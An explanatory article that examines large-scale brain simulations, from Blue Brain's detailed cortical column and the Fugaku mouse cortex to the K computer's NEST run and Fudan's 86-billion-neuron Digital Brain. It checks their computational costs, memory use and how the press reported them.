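Simulating a neuron in this detail takes much more arithmetic than simulating a point neuron. Suppose a neuron has 300 compartments with 10 variables each, and the program uses steps of 0.025 milliseconds to follow the fast sodium gates. The program must then update variables 120 million times per second of brain time. A point neuron with one variable and steps of 0.1 milliseconds needs 10,000 updates. The voltages in a compartmental neuron also depend on one another, so the program has to solve for them together at every step.

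Blue Brain first planned to simulate far fewer neurons than IBM did on a similar number of processors, but in more detail. Boston University reported that Markram planned to simulate the 10,000 neurons of a rat's neocortical column, a small cylinder of cortex, and rated the Blue Gene computer at 22.8 teraflop/s (22.8 × 10^12 operations per second). Based on the speed Modha gave for IBM's larger Blue Gene/L, that is about 8,100 processors. IBM ran its mouse-sized network of 16 million point neurons on almost exactly that many.

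### The 2015 reconstruction of rat cortex

Markram and colleagues published Blue Brain's main result in *Cell* in 2015 as *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*. They modelled about 0.29 cubic millimetres of a young rat's somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. The model had about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. IBM's larger cat-scale network had about 50,000 times as many neurons.

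The reconstruction distinguished 55 types of neuron by shape and layer, and 207 by shape, layer and electrical behaviour. Neurons averaged only about 1,200 synapses each, because the model left out the many that arrive from outside the block. A program placed synapses where axons and dendrites came close, then removed enough of them to match measured densities.

The team reported that the network reproduced the results of a range of experiments on living tissue without being adjusted for each one. It also found that a small change in the calcium concentration around the cells could switch the network sharply between large groups of neurons firing together and neurons firing more independently.

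These comparisons are a stronger test than a neuron count because the model could have failed them, but they do not show that every result required the branches. For example, calcium acts in the model mainly by changing how reliably synapses transmit, and a point-neuron network can include that effect too. Blue Brain researchers later developed an automatic way to reduce the detailed network to point neurons, which lets them compare the two directly. The main difficulty was representing synapses from separate branches when there was only a cell body to attach them to.

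### Is the detail necessary?

Markram wanted so much detail mainly to study disease and to bring scattered results together in one model. According to IEEE Spectrum, he was using Blue Brain to investigate the roots of disorders such as Alzheimer's disease and autism. If a disorder or a drug changes a particular ion channel, researchers can't study the effect directly in a model without that channel. Fan and Markram (2019), in *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience*, complain that specialization had left neuroscience with huge amounts of disconnected data, each set limited to one level of the brain.

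The IBM group later defended its own level of detail by arguing that neurons communicate through spikes, so a network that reproduced the brain's whole pattern of spikes would reproduce its computation, whatever the model neurons had inside. Supporters of finer models can accept this and still object that a point neuron will not produce the right spikes. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how well a simple model can predict when a complicated neuron will fire, which researchers can test.

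Beniaguev, Segev and London tested this in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). They took a detailed compartmental model of one large neuron from rat cortex, gave it many patterns of synaptic input and trained artificial neural networks to predict its spikes. The networks needed five to eight layers to do so accurately. When they removed one kind of synaptic channel, the NMDA receptor, from the neuron model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. NMDA receptors pass more current when the voltage around them is already high, so inputs on the same branch reinforce each other.

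Aizenbud, Segev and colleagues then used deep learning to compare model neurons from human and rat cortex. The human neurons turned input into spikes in a significantly more complex way, mainly because their dendrites had a larger surface and branched differently, and because of the density and strength of their NMDA receptors. A point neuron that is adequate for modeling a rat cell may therefore leave out more when it models a human one.

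This is good evidence that summing the inputs at one point loses something, but weaker evidence that a brain simulation needs compartments. In both studies the artificial networks imitated computer models of neurons, so the results depend on those models being right. A neuron may also be capable of complicated responses that matter little to how the whole network of neurons works. And if an artificial network can predict the spikes, a simulation could in principle use it instead of modeling the channels and branches.

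The opposite worry is that modellers can't measure most of the detail they add. In Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski placed the IBM model at the simple extreme and the Blue Brain model at the realistic one. He wrote that a simplified model may leave out something essential, but that in a biophysical one "the number of details is nearly infinite and much of it is unknown". He suggested that Modha and Markram compare their models directly to find out how much function the simpler neurons lose.

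Every unmeasured detail is a free parameter, a number the modeller has to choose. With ten types of channel in three regions of a cell, there are 30 densities to set, and many combinations may fit the same recordings. In 2004, Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a circuit of only three model neurons, which represented part of a crustacean's nervous system. Hundreds of thousands of versions produced a realistic rhythm, often with very different channels and synapses. A model can therefore produce the right output with the wrong parts, and it may then give the wrong answer when someone uses it to predict the effect of a drug, which is the sort of question that justified the detail.

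Seung thought the problem would be manageable if neurons of the same type behave alike, because researchers would then need one good model for each type rather than for each cell. The 2015 reconstruction took this approach, with 207 types. But Seung also thought Blue Brain lacked a clear criterion for judging success and had to guess its wiring. More accurate neuron models would not correct errors in that wiring.

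Blue Brain also falls short of Markram's own standard of completeness. His model is far more complex than IBM's, but it too "simplifies the behavior of actual neurons," according to the science review Inference. Seung noted that transmitter molecules can drift out of one synapse and affect distant cells, and that each ion channel is a machine made of atoms. A model of an epilepsy drug's effects needs to include the channels the drug acts on, but a larger network of point neurons may be better for studying how activity spreads across the whole cortex. Markram was right that IBM's network couldn't answer many questions about neurons, but he hadn't shown that a useful model of the cortex must divide neurons into compartments.

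### The promise of a human brain in ten years

In a 2009 TED talk, a few months before he accused Modha of deceiving the public, Markram said of simulating the human brain's 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, "We can do it within 10 years." Upcarta connects his ambition partly to his son's autism and to his frustration that thousands of neuroscience papers had led to so little progress on treatment. According to Orbiter, he also told the audience that if the project succeeded, it would send a hologram to talk to them in ten years. On the talk's tenth anniversary, Orbiter wrote that he had not succeeded.

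Many neuroscientists had doubted the plan from the start, according to ArtsJournal's *Ten Years Ago A Neuroscientist Said He Could Build A Human Brain*. The European Union still backed it, and the Human Brain Project began in 2013 with Markram as its leading figure. Its approved budget was more than a billion euros over ten years, according to Inference.

In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter that criticized the project's narrow approach and its management. After an independent review, the project dissolved the three-member executive committee that Markram had led and shifted its emphasis to databases, software and computing services for other researchers. It ended in 2023 after spending roughly 600 million euros. It left behind a research platform called EBRAINS but did not produce a cell-by-cell simulation of a human brain. Blue Brain itself closed at the end of 2024.

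Computing power was only part of the problem. The reconstruction Markram published in 2015, six years into his ten-year timeline, had about 1/2,800,000 of the neurons he had promised. His team had needed years of experiments to characterize the cells in that small block of rat cortex, and comparable data for a whole human brain did not exist.

### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

A different group ran the largest test of how much computation compartments require. In November 2025, researchers from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle reported a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, report that it had 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, used 145,728 of the machine's nodes, and ran at an estimated 7.31 petaflop/s. It was at most 32 times slower than real time, according to GeekWire (2025).

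Simulating one second took 32 seconds at 7.31 × 10^15 operations per second, or about 2.3 × 10^17 operations in total. Divided among 9 million neurons, that is about 26 billion operations per neuron per simulated second. This estimate is rough because the speed is itself an estimate, 32 seconds is an upper limit, and the two figures may not describe exactly the same run.

IBM's cat-scale simulation, with 900 million point neurons, is a useful comparison. Nobody published its sustained speed, so the estimate below uses the computer's rated speed and the slow-down factor of 83, which makes it a maximum.

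| | IBM, cat-scale (2009) | Fugaku, mouse cortex (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 900 million | 9 million |
| Synapses per neuron | 10,000 | about 2,900 |
| Neurons per processor core | about 6,100 | about 1.3 |
| Slow-down factor | 83 | at most 32 |
| Operations per neuron per simulated second | at most 46 million | about 26 billion |

A compartmental neuron on Fugaku thus took at least 560 times as many operations as one of IBM's point neurons, even though it had fewer than a third as many synapses. Fugaku achieved less than 2 percent of its benchmark speed in the simulation, and Dawn probably fell well short of its rated speed too, so the true ratio is probably much higher. Using the full speed of both machines gives a ratio of about 30,000.

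The neurons on Fugaku had hundreds of compartments each, but they were simpler than Blue Brain's in one respect. Neulite's *Publication*, a page from the simulation program's developers, describes the neurons as a "perisomatic model". In the Allen Institute's cell models, this term means that the voltage-dependent ion channels are around the cell body and the dendrites are passive, meaning they conduct signals but have no such channels. Adding these channels to the dendrites would require even more computation.

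The Allen Institute's press release called the result a "virtual copy of a whole mouse cortex" and suggested that researchers could use it to watch damage from Alzheimer's disease spread. Tadashi Yamazaki, one of the project's leaders, explained why he preferred such models by saying "God is in the details". Anton Arkhipov, a neuroscientist at the institute, was more cautious. He told GeekWire that the model's synapses could not learn, and that it lacked very detailed sensory input and neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole populations of neurons respond. He added that a model can fit on a supercomputer and still be incomplete or wrong, and that biological realism would require much more experimental data.

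Arkhipov also said that Fugaku could fit a simulation of a whole macaque brain, which has 6 billion neurons, about 670 times as many as the mouse simulation. If the running time grew in proportion, one second of macaque brain activity would take about six hours to compute.

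## Speed and memory: the K computer's one percent of a brain

Networks of simple neurons can run very slowly too. In 2013 the K computer, a Japanese machine that had been the world's fastest two years earlier, took 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity in a network of point neurons, 2,400 times slower than real time. Researchers from the Japanese institute RIKEN, the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) and the Jülich Research Centre in Germany ran the simulation with NEST, a free program that neuroscientists use on both laptops and supercomputers.

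RIKEN's announcement, *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013), gives 1.73 billion neurons, 10.4 trillion synapses, 82,944 processors and about 1 petabyte of memory. The team's technical paper, *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers* (Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues, 2014), reports slightly more neurons (1.86 billion) and synapses (11.1 trillion). It also reports 2,482 seconds of computing, after 13 minutes building the network.

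### A test of software and machine

RIKEN said that the neurons had random connections and that the simulation "was not supposed to provide new insight into the brain". The researchers wanted to find out how large a network the new version of NEST could handle and what K could do.

The network was very simple. Four-fifths of the neurons were excitatory, meaning their spikes raised the voltage of the neurons they reached. The rest were inhibitory and lowered it. All were leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with the same settings, and each received about 6,000 synapses from neurons anywhere in the network. The model had no layers, areas or senses. OIST reported an average firing rate of 4.4 spikes per second.

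Random wiring is unrealistic, but it made the test harder for the computer. About half of a cortical neuron's inputs come from nearby, so a program can save memory by keeping neighbouring neurons on the same processors. A random network has no neighbourhoods to group this way, and Kunkel and colleagues describe it as the worst case for memory and communication. They note that IBM had fitted 1.6 billion neurons into about a seventh of the memory by using a modular network. IBM's 2012 run had far more neurons, so RIKEN claimed only the largest "general" simulation.

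Kunkel and colleagues also had a scientific reason for wanting large networks. A model of a small patch of cortex lacks the half of each neuron's inputs that come from elsewhere, and modellers usually substitute random or constant input. A brain-scale model could generate those inputs itself. This is a better argument for size than a comparison with an animal, although the 2013 network did not yet generate the inputs this way.

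### Checking the percentage

RIKEN described the network as 1 percent of "the neuronal network in the brain". The actual share depends on what one counts.

| Total for comparison | Share in the 2013 announcement |
|---|---|
| 86 billion neurons in the whole brain | 2.0% |
| 16 to 23 billion neurons in the cortex | 7.5 to 10.8% |
| 10^14 synapses | 10.4% |
| 10^15 synapses | 1.0% |

The simulated network had 1 percent of a human brain's synapses only if the brain has as many as the highest common estimate. The team probably used that estimate, since OIST, like Izhikevich, assumed about ten thousand synapses per neuron.

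The researchers later described the same achievement in two other ways. In *Ready for Exascale*, a 2018 press release from JARA, a research alliance that includes Jülich, project leader Markus Diesmann spoke of about one percent of the brain's neurons "with all their connections". *Extremely Scalable Spiking Neuronal Network Simulation Code* (Jordan, Ippen and colleagues, 2018), the study that the release announced, gave the figure as about 10 percent of the human cortex. Both are reasonable rough figures, but a reader who saw only the percentages might think the simulation had grown tenfold.

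### From network to processing power

Some reports, such as Scientific Computing World's, repeated RIKEN's wording. The Conversation's *Japanese supercomputer takes big byte out of the brain* changed it to "about 1% of the raw processing power of a human brain". io9's *This computer took 40 minutes to simulate one second of brain activity* treated the run as evidence of how far computers were from the brain's "computational power". TOP500 republished a Gizmodo story headlined *An 83,000-Processor Supercomputer Can Only Match 1% of Your Brain*.

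News outlets reported the simulation again in January 2014 as if it were new. *Supercomputer models one second of human brain activity* (Sparkes, 2014), in The Telegraph, called it the most accurate simulation of the human brain to date. Nobody had tested its accuracy, and a randomly connected network was unlikely to be the most accurate. Popular Science's *Supercomputer Takes 40 Minutes To Create Super-Detailed Model Of 1 Second* followed The Telegraph, while Ghose's *Supercomputer Takes 40 Minutes To Model 1 Second of Brain Activity* concluded that K was "no match for the humble human brain".

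The one percent describes the size of the simulated network, while processing power is a rate. If processing power means how much brain activity a computer can simulate in a given time, K's share was 1 percent divided by 2,400, or about 0.0004 percent. That figure would also be misleading, because it treats all the time K spent on the simulation as a measure of what a brain does, when much of that time went on problems specific to this program and machine.

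A similar confusion affected the forecast. Diesmann told RIKEN that if petascale computers could represent 1 percent of a human brain's network, exascale computers could simulate the whole brain, and he hoped to have such computers within a decade. By the time of Ghose's article, the goal had become a real-time simulation, which might be feasible by the end of the decade. A computer 100 times as large as K might hold a network 100 times as large, but with the same efficiency it would still need 40 minutes to simulate one second of brain activity.

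### Where the petabyte went

NEST stored a separate record for every synapse. RIKEN gave its size as 24 bytes for a synapse between two excitatory neurons, the only kind that could learn. According to Kunkel and colleagues, the weight takes up 8 bytes, and a trace of recent activity, which the learning rule needs, takes up another 8. The delay and the type of synapse share 4 bytes, the target neuron's index needs 2, and the last 2 are empty. If every synapse had a record of this size, the total would be

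$$24 \times 10.4 \times 10^{12} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

or 250 terabytes. A brain with 10^14 synapses would need 2.4 petabytes and one with 10^15 would need 24, while K had 1.4 petabytes in all. Jordan and colleagues estimate 1.6 petabytes for the 10^14 synapses of a human cortex, because they allow only two 8-byte numbers per synapse.

The records account for only a quarter of the petabyte that K used. Most of the rest held the data needed to find the right record when a spike arrived. Kunkel and colleagues published the size of each data structure, so we can estimate how their slightly larger run used its memory. K had 663,552 cores, eight per processor, and every core kept its own directory of all the neurons in the network.

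| Use of memory | Size of each item | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse records | 24 bytes if the synapse can learn, 16 if it can't | 230 TB |
| Lists that hold the records | 24 bytes for nearly every synapse | 270 TB |
| Directories showing which neurons have targets on a core | about a third of a byte per neuron, on every core | 410 TB |
| Program, message buffers and neurons | various | 50 TB |

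These add up to 0.96 petabytes. The run used 1.07 petabytes, and the researchers note that their memory model somewhat underestimates memory use. The simulation therefore used about 96 bytes per synapse, compared with 16 in IBM's cat-scale simulations.

The directories would also grow fastest, because every core needed an entry for every neuron, even though each core held targets for very few of them. With 86 billion neurons, the directory would take up about 29 gigabytes on each core, and K had 2 gigabytes per core. Kunkel and colleagues recognized that exascale computers would probably require a new design, so Diesmann's forecast depended on software that did not exist when he made it.

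The 2013 run had itself required a rewrite of NEST. *Supercomputers Ready for Use as Discovery Machines for Neuroscience*, the team's report on the previous version, gave K's capacity as 100 million neurons and a trillion synapses with random wiring. In that version, a synapse that was alone in its list took 48 bytes for its record and 136 for the list, so the 11.1 trillion synapses would have needed about 2 petabytes at that rate. The new version made room for them by shrinking the records and using much simpler lists when a neuron had only one target on a core.

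### Why one second took 40 minutes

K spent very little of the 40 minutes on the neurons' equations. Updating a neuron takes about ten arithmetic operations, according to Kunkel and colleagues, and the program updated each of the 1.86 billion neurons 10,000 times per simulated second, for a total of 1.9 × 10^14 operations. At its peak speed of 11.3 petaflop/s, K could in principle have done these in less than a fiftieth of a second. Even if each of the 50 trillion synaptic events needed 20 operations, they would add about a tenth of a second.

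The simulation spent most of its time getting spikes to their targets. In *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (2021), Pronold, Jordan and colleagues explain that NEST's processors exchange all their recent spikes at regular intervals, deliver them to their targets and then update the neurons until the next exchange.

The shortest delay in the network determines how long the processors can work between exchanges, because no spike can affect another neuron sooner than that. In the K simulation this delay was 1.5 milliseconds, so the processors had to exchange spikes 667 times per simulated second, and none could continue until all had taken part.

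Because NEST sent every spike to every processor, each core had to check about 8.4 billion spikes against its directory for every simulated second. Each spike had only 6,000 targets spread across 663,552 cores, so a core needed only about 76 million of the spikes, fewer than one in a hundred.

When a core found a relevant spike, it had to fetch the synapse record and then the target neuron's input slot from memory. Processors fetch memory in blocks and keep recently used blocks in a small, fast store called a cache. This works well on a laptop, where a neuron's synapses can be stored side by side and read in order. On K, more than 99 percent of the synapse lists contained a single synapse, so the next record was almost always elsewhere in memory and the arithmetic units had to wait for it.

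Kunkel and colleagues also ran the network on a laptop, which shows how much spreading the work across so many processors slowed the simulation on K. One laptop core took 35.5 seconds to simulate a second of activity in 11,250 neurons, again with 6,000 synapses each. A core on K held about 2,800 neurons, a quarter as many, and took 70 times as long. The laptop's core may have been faster, but that could explain only a small part of the gap.

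IBM's rat-scale simulation processed about 50 billion synaptic events per second of computing on 32,768 processors, at a firing rate of 1 hertz. NEST processed about 20 billion on K, with 20 times as many cores. IBM's network was easier to run because it had a simpler structure and a time step ten times as long. IBM's program, C2, also sent spikes only to processors that had targets for them.

Supercomputer networks work best with large messages, so sending fewer spikes doesn't solve every communication problem. In Feng and colleagues' 2026 simulation on LineShine, the average message was 357 bytes, but network links typically approach full speed only with packets of 4 to 8 kilobytes. Their program therefore bundles messages going the same way.

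### The same network on better software

At K's speed, simulating an hour of brain activity would have taken the entire machine 103 days. This was a serious limitation because the program's synapses were designed to learn, and learning takes minutes or hours of brain activity. The simulation covered only one second, although most of its synapse memory held records that included a learning rule.

Jordan and colleagues removed the directories in 2018. Their version of NEST determines which processors hold each neuron's targets before the simulation starts, then sends each spike only to those processors. The memory needed on each processor no longer grows with the size of the network.

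They tested the new version on JUQUEEN, a supercomputer at Jülich. JARA reports that simulating one second of a network with 0.52 billion neurons and 5.8 trillion synapses took 5.2 minutes, down from 28.5 minutes with the old version on the same machine. The simulation had run 1,710 times slower than real time, and now ran 312 times slower.

Changing only the software cut the original time by about half. The researchers then ran 64 streams of instructions on each processor instead of 8, which cut the remaining time by about 60 percent. The old version could not have benefited in this way, because it ran hardly any faster with 16 streams than with 8 and ran out of memory with 32.

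The new version simulated 1.51 billion neurons with 16.8 trillion synapses on K, and Jordan and colleagues estimated that the network could have been 20 percent larger. It had a fifth fewer neurons than the earlier record but one and a half times as many synapses, so the neuron count alone would not have shown that the software had improved.

Feldman (2018), in *Software Breakthrough Paves the Way for Full Brain Simulations on Exascale Supercomputers*, suggested that an exaflop computer might cut the 5.2 minutes to 15 seconds if the software scaled linearly. That would be a 21-fold speedup, but an exaflop computer has about 170 times JUQUEEN's peak speed, so linear scaling would give less than 2 seconds. Neither figure is a safe prediction, because arithmetic did not limit the simulation's speed. When Jordan and colleagues ran a network of 1.15 million neurons on increasing numbers of JUQUEEN's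 processors, it stopped getting faster at 8,192 processors, while still 16 times slower than real time, mainly because of the time spent on communication.

NEST has continued to get faster. Pronold and colleagues found that every stream of instructions was still reading through all the spikes that reached its processor. Sorting the spikes first cut simulation time by up to 40 percent. In *Continuous benchmarking*, Vogelsang, Lober and colleagues (2026) compared two later releases on one supercomputer, using three standard networks. The newer release simulated them in 26, 37 and 60 percent less time, partly because its streams spent less time waiting for one another. As spike delivery became faster, communication between processors took up a larger share of the simulation time.

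A slow-down factor therefore depends on the program and the computer as well as the network. Researchers can separate these influences by running one model on several systems, as *Constructive community race* (2025) does with a model of a small patch of cortex. The slow-down of a larger model can also vary between systems. *A multi-scale layer-resolved spiking network model of resting-state dynamics in macaque visual cortical areas* reports that its simulation took about 12 minutes per second of brain time on 1,024 of JUQUEEN's processors, a factor of about 720. Golosio and colleagues later ran the macaque model on graphics processors with a factor of about 15. Some of the difference may come from the firing rates, since the model can settle into more or less active states.

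## Reaching the human neuron count: completed runs, projections and unstored synapses

Reports of human-scale simulations have covered networks with stored synapses, networks that ran without storing them, and networks that nobody had run, for which researchers had only estimated the memory. The K computer needed a petabyte of memory to simulate fewer than 2 billion neurons. Eight years earlier, Eugene Izhikevich had simulated about 50 times as many on 27 processors. A program can do this by recomputing a neuron's synapses each time the neuron fires instead of storing them, but the synapses then cannot change through learning.

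| Network | What happened | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Slow-down factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | Ran on 27 processors | 100 billion | almost 10^15 | almost 10,000 | 4.3 million |
| Human-scale cerebellum, K computer | Ran on 82,944 processors | 68 billion | about 6 trillion (estimate) | about 85 | 416 |
| Digital Brain, Fudan University | Ran on 14,012 graphics processors | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | about 560 | 65 to 119 |
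| JUPITER projection, 2025 | Researchers estimated the memory | 20 billion | 10^14 | 5,000 | no estimate |
| CerebroSim, LineShine, 2026 | Ran on 18,432 nodes | 86 billion | 10^14 | about 1,160 | not published |

### Izhikevich's 100 billion neurons

Izhikevich finished his run on 27 October 2005. According to his own account, *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models* (2005), the model had 10^11 neurons and almost 10^15 synapses. It represented a sheet of cortex 300 millimetres square and several parts of the thalamus. He reported alpha and gamma rhythms, and clusters of neurons that switched between active and quiet states. The run simulated only one second of activity, which is long enough for about ten cycles of an alpha rhythm.

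The 10^15 synapses cannot have been stored in memory, because at one byte each they would have filled a petabyte, or 37 terabytes for each of the 27 processors. TCU 360, a student news outlet that covered a lecture by Izhikevich, reported that the run processed more than 10,000 terabytes of data. That is about 10 bytes per synapse, a plausible size for a synapse's record. The most likely explanation is that the program generated each neuron's synapses when it needed them and then discarded them.

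Each processor had time to do this. If the neurons fired once per second on average, it handled about 8.6 million synaptic events per second, which left a 3-gigahertz processor roughly 350 clock cycles per event.

The method requires synapses that stay fixed, and a description of the model on acamedia.info confirms that it had "no plasticity". Izhikevich's *Large scale model of the human brain* presents a later model with learning synapses, which had one million neurons and almost half a billion synapses. That is 100,000 times fewer neurons and about 2 million times fewer synapses than the earlier model had.

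Izhikevich told his audience that a human-sized model might run in real time by 2016 on just under a million processors. To reach real time, his 2005 run would have needed about 117 million of the processors it used, even with the work divided perfectly among them, so each of the 2016 processors would have had to be more than 100 times as fast.

### How a program recomputes a synapse

Researchers call the technique procedural connectivity. *Fast Simulation of a Multi-Area Spiking Network Model of Macaque Cortex* defines it as generating connections and weights only when spikes need them, with no connectivity data in the graphics processor's memory. It works like this:

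1. Before the run, the program stores a rule for each pair of neuron groups. The rule might give the number of connections that a neuron in the first group makes in the second, and the average and spread of their weights and delays.
2. When a neuron fires, the program combines the neuron's number, the rule's number and a seed for the whole network into one starting value.
3. It feeds this value to a pseudo-random number generator, a formula whose output looks random but is always the same for the same starting value.
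4. It turns the output into synapses. If the second group has 10,000 neurons, a first number of 0.3142 makes neuron 3,142 a target, and the next numbers set that synapse's weight and delay.
5. It adds each weight to the target's input at the right time and discards the list. When the neuron fires again, the same starting value produces the same synapses.

Recomputing synapses instead of storing them saves memory but takes more arithmetic, which is worthwhile on many machines. Knight and Nowotny (2020), in *Larger GPU-accelerated brain simulations with procedural connectivity*, note that graphics processors often have spare computing power in spiking simulations because memory can't supply data fast enough. They ran the model of macaque visual cortex on a single graphics processor, up to 35 percent faster than an earlier run on more than 1,000 supercomputer nodes. Golosio and colleagues, who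 stored the same model's synapses, needed at least eight graphics processors with 64 gigabytes each.

The memory saving would be much larger for a human brain. *Simulation of Large Scale Neural Models With Event-Driven Connectivity Generation* estimates that recording which connections exist, without their weights, would take about 100 terabytes.

If synapses are fixed, a neuron receives the same input whether the program looks up a weight or recalculates it, so recomputing synapses is a legitimate way to run a simulation. Knight and Nowotny's results matched those from the supercomputer. But the number of recomputed synapses measures how much work the program did to deliver spikes, not how much information the network held, because a few rules and one seed describe the whole wiring diagram.

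The method fails when synapses learn, because the seed can reproduce only their initial weights. Once a synapse has learned, its weight depends on when its two neurons have fired, so the program must either store the new weight or replay the firing history. Storing only the changed synapses would help if there were few of them, but in a network like IBM's C2, where any synapse may change whenever one of its neurons fires, they would soon take up nearly all the memory saved.

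Changes in synaptic strength are easier to accommodate when a neuron's recent activity weakens all of its outgoing synapses equally, because the simulation then needs to store only one extra number per neuron. Measured wiring is harder to accommodate because a random generator can't reproduce a connectome from a short rule.

### The cerebellum on the K computer

A simulation can have many neurons without having many synapses. IBM's 2012 simulation had more than six times the human number of neurons (Popular Science, 2013), but it modelled a planned chip. Tadashi Yamazaki, who later helped lead the mouse-cortex simulation on Fugaku, chose the cerebellum, which holds most of the human brain's neurons. His group simulated one with 68 billion neurons on 82,944 of the K computer's processors.

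*Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that the run took 416 seconds to compute one second of brain time, in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. It gives the cerebellum an average of only 85 synapses per neuron. If the model followed that average, it had about 5.8 trillion synapses, roughly half as many as K's "one percent" network of 2013, although it had nearly 37 times as many neurons.

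The cerebellum also has a regular, layered structure, so the group's program, MONET, divided the layers into tiles and gave each processor one. On the same number of processors, the cerebellum simulation ran six times faster than the randomly connected network of 2013.

According to Lu and colleagues, a cortical network simulated on K had 6 billion neurons and 24.5 trillion synapses, with connections that depended on the distance between neurons. It ran on 63,504 processors, 322 times slower than real time. Because each cortical neuron had thousands of synapses, K could hold more than ten times as many cerebellar neurons as cortical ones.

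### Fudan University's Digital Brain

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai combined the cortex and cerebellum in one network of 86 billion neurons. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) assigned about 16.3 billion neurons to the cortex, 69 billion to the cerebellum, and the rest to the brainstem and other structures beneath the cortex. All the neurons were of the leaky integrate-and-fire type. The network ran on 3,503 nodes with 14,012 graphics processors.

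The wiring came partly from MRI scans of one person, Jianfeng Feng, the project's senior researcher. The team divided his brain into cubes, or voxels, 3 millimetres on a side, and set the number of neurons in each according to how much grey matter it contained. They estimated the probability of a connection between any two voxels from a second type of scan, which tracks water moving along nerve fibres. The program then chose the individual connections at random, using these probabilities.

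These scans constrain the network only coarsely. An average cortical voxel contained about 834,000 model neurons, and the scans can't show which of them connect to which neurons elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that the scans also can't show the direction of a connection.

The measured layout still made the simulation harder to run. An artificial network with the same number of neurons and synapses per neuron, but with each voxel connected to only two neighbours, ran considerably faster. Real brains have a few heavily connected regions, which overload some processors while others wait. Lu and colleagues reduced the problem by placing neurons that often exchange spikes on the same processor and by sending traffic between groups of processors through relay processors.

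Each simulated second took 65 seconds to compute when neurons fired at an average of about 7 hertz, 78.8 seconds at 15 hertz and 118.8 seconds at 30 hertz. A straight line through the first and last figures suggests that about 50 of the 65 seconds would remain if no neurons fired, so at 7 hertz most of the time probably went on updating neurons and synchronizing the processors.

Two simplifications helped. The program used 1-millisecond steps, ten times as long as those in the K runs, and left out the differences in how long spikes take to arrive in a brain. The team compared its steps with ones a thousand times shorter and found errors of about 5 percent in the neurons' voltages over one second, and larger errors in longer simulations.

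Even a simulation running 65 times slower than real time is too slow for many questions. Wang and Aimone (2024) wrote in a commentary on the work, *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, that learning takes seconds to months and that many neurological conditions develop over weeks or months. With a 65-fold slowdown, simulating a month of brain activity would occupy the whole machine for more than five years.

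#### How many synapses, and were they stored?

The team set an average of 1,000 incoming synapses per neuron in the cortex and 100 in the cerebellum, and acknowledged that real neurons may have as many as 10,000. Multiplied by the number of neurons in each region, these averages give 23.9 trillion synapses, exactly half the published total of 47.8 trillion. The model has two types of excitatory synaptic channel and two types of inhibitory channel, so the team may have counted each connection twice, once for each of its channel types.

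Wang and Aimone said the network had roughly a tenth of the brain's synapses. But they estimated that the brain has 10^15 synapses, of which 47.8 trillion is about 5 percent and 23.9 trillion is 2.4 percent.

Published descriptions differ on whether the Digital Brain stored its individual synapses. Golosio and colleagues list it among simulations that do not store information on individual synapses, but Lu and colleagues describe tables that hold, for every synapse, the sending neuron's processor and number and the synapse's type and weight.

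The machine's graphics processors had 224 terabytes of memory. Each entry needs a little over 5 bytes to identify the sending neuron and the synapse type, plus space for the weight. Storing 47.8 trillion entries would leave only 4.7 bytes for each, which is too few. Storing 23.9 trillion would leave 9.4 bytes, which is just about enough, so the tables are possible if the lower count is the real number of connections. In either case, the synapses did not learn during the simulation.

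#### The comparison with brain scans

Lu and colleagues compared the model's activity with functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. The program adjusted synapse strengths in a much smaller version, with 200 million neurons and 100 synapses per neuron, until the simulated blood-oxygen signal followed the recorded one. The researchers then used the resulting statistics to set up the network of 86 billion neurons.

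For a resting brain, the average correlation between the two signals was 0.93. The program had adjusted the model to follow those same recordings, which makes the high correlation less impressive. A visual task was a better test, because the researchers fitted only the input to the primary visual area and let the activity spread through the rest of the model. The average correlation fell to 0.53 across the brain and to 0.37 in the structures beneath the cortex.

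The team also used the simulated activity to predict how pleasant the participant would find 30 pictures. The predictions correlated with the participant's ratings at 0.575. The only participant was one of the paper's authors, so the result is weak evidence about other people's brains. The test also doesn't show that 86 billion neurons were necessary, since the team fitted the model with fewer than one four-hundredth of that number.

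### The projection for JUPITER

In December 2025, Golosio and colleagues wrote that their program could simulate 20 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses on JUPITER, a new exascale supercomputer at Jülich. The largest network they ran had 230.4 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, on 1,024 graphics processors of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. The projected network has 87 times as many neurons and 39 times as many synapses.

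The researchers based their estimates for larger networks on dry runs. In their program, each process builds its own part of the network without communicating with the others, so four processes on a single node can build their parts of a network meant for thousands of nodes without the rest being built. The researchers measured how much memory and time this took. No neurons fire in a dry run, so it can't be used to estimate how fast the finished network would run.

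The team compared its estimates with real runs on up to 256 of Leonardo's nodes. With the two fastest of the program's four memory settings, the real runs needed more memory on each graphics processor than the dry runs had suggested. The setting that uses the least graphics memory keeps much of the routing data in the node's ordinary memory and runs more slowly, but could reach 4,096 nodes according to the dry runs. The JUPITER figure is a further extrapolation, because that machine has different processors and almost twice as many nodes as Leonardo.

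The projected 20 billion neurons and 10^14 synapses also don't match the density of the test network, in which each neuron had 11,250 incoming synapses. At that density, 20 billion neurons would have 2.25 × 10^14 synapses, and 10^14 synapses would supply only 8.9 billion neurons. The researchers probably meant both numbers as orders of magnitude. They also wrote that Leonardo could hold 3.5 × 10^13 synapses, about 10 percent of those in the human cortex. By that measure, 10^14 synapses would be less than 30 percent of the cortex's total.

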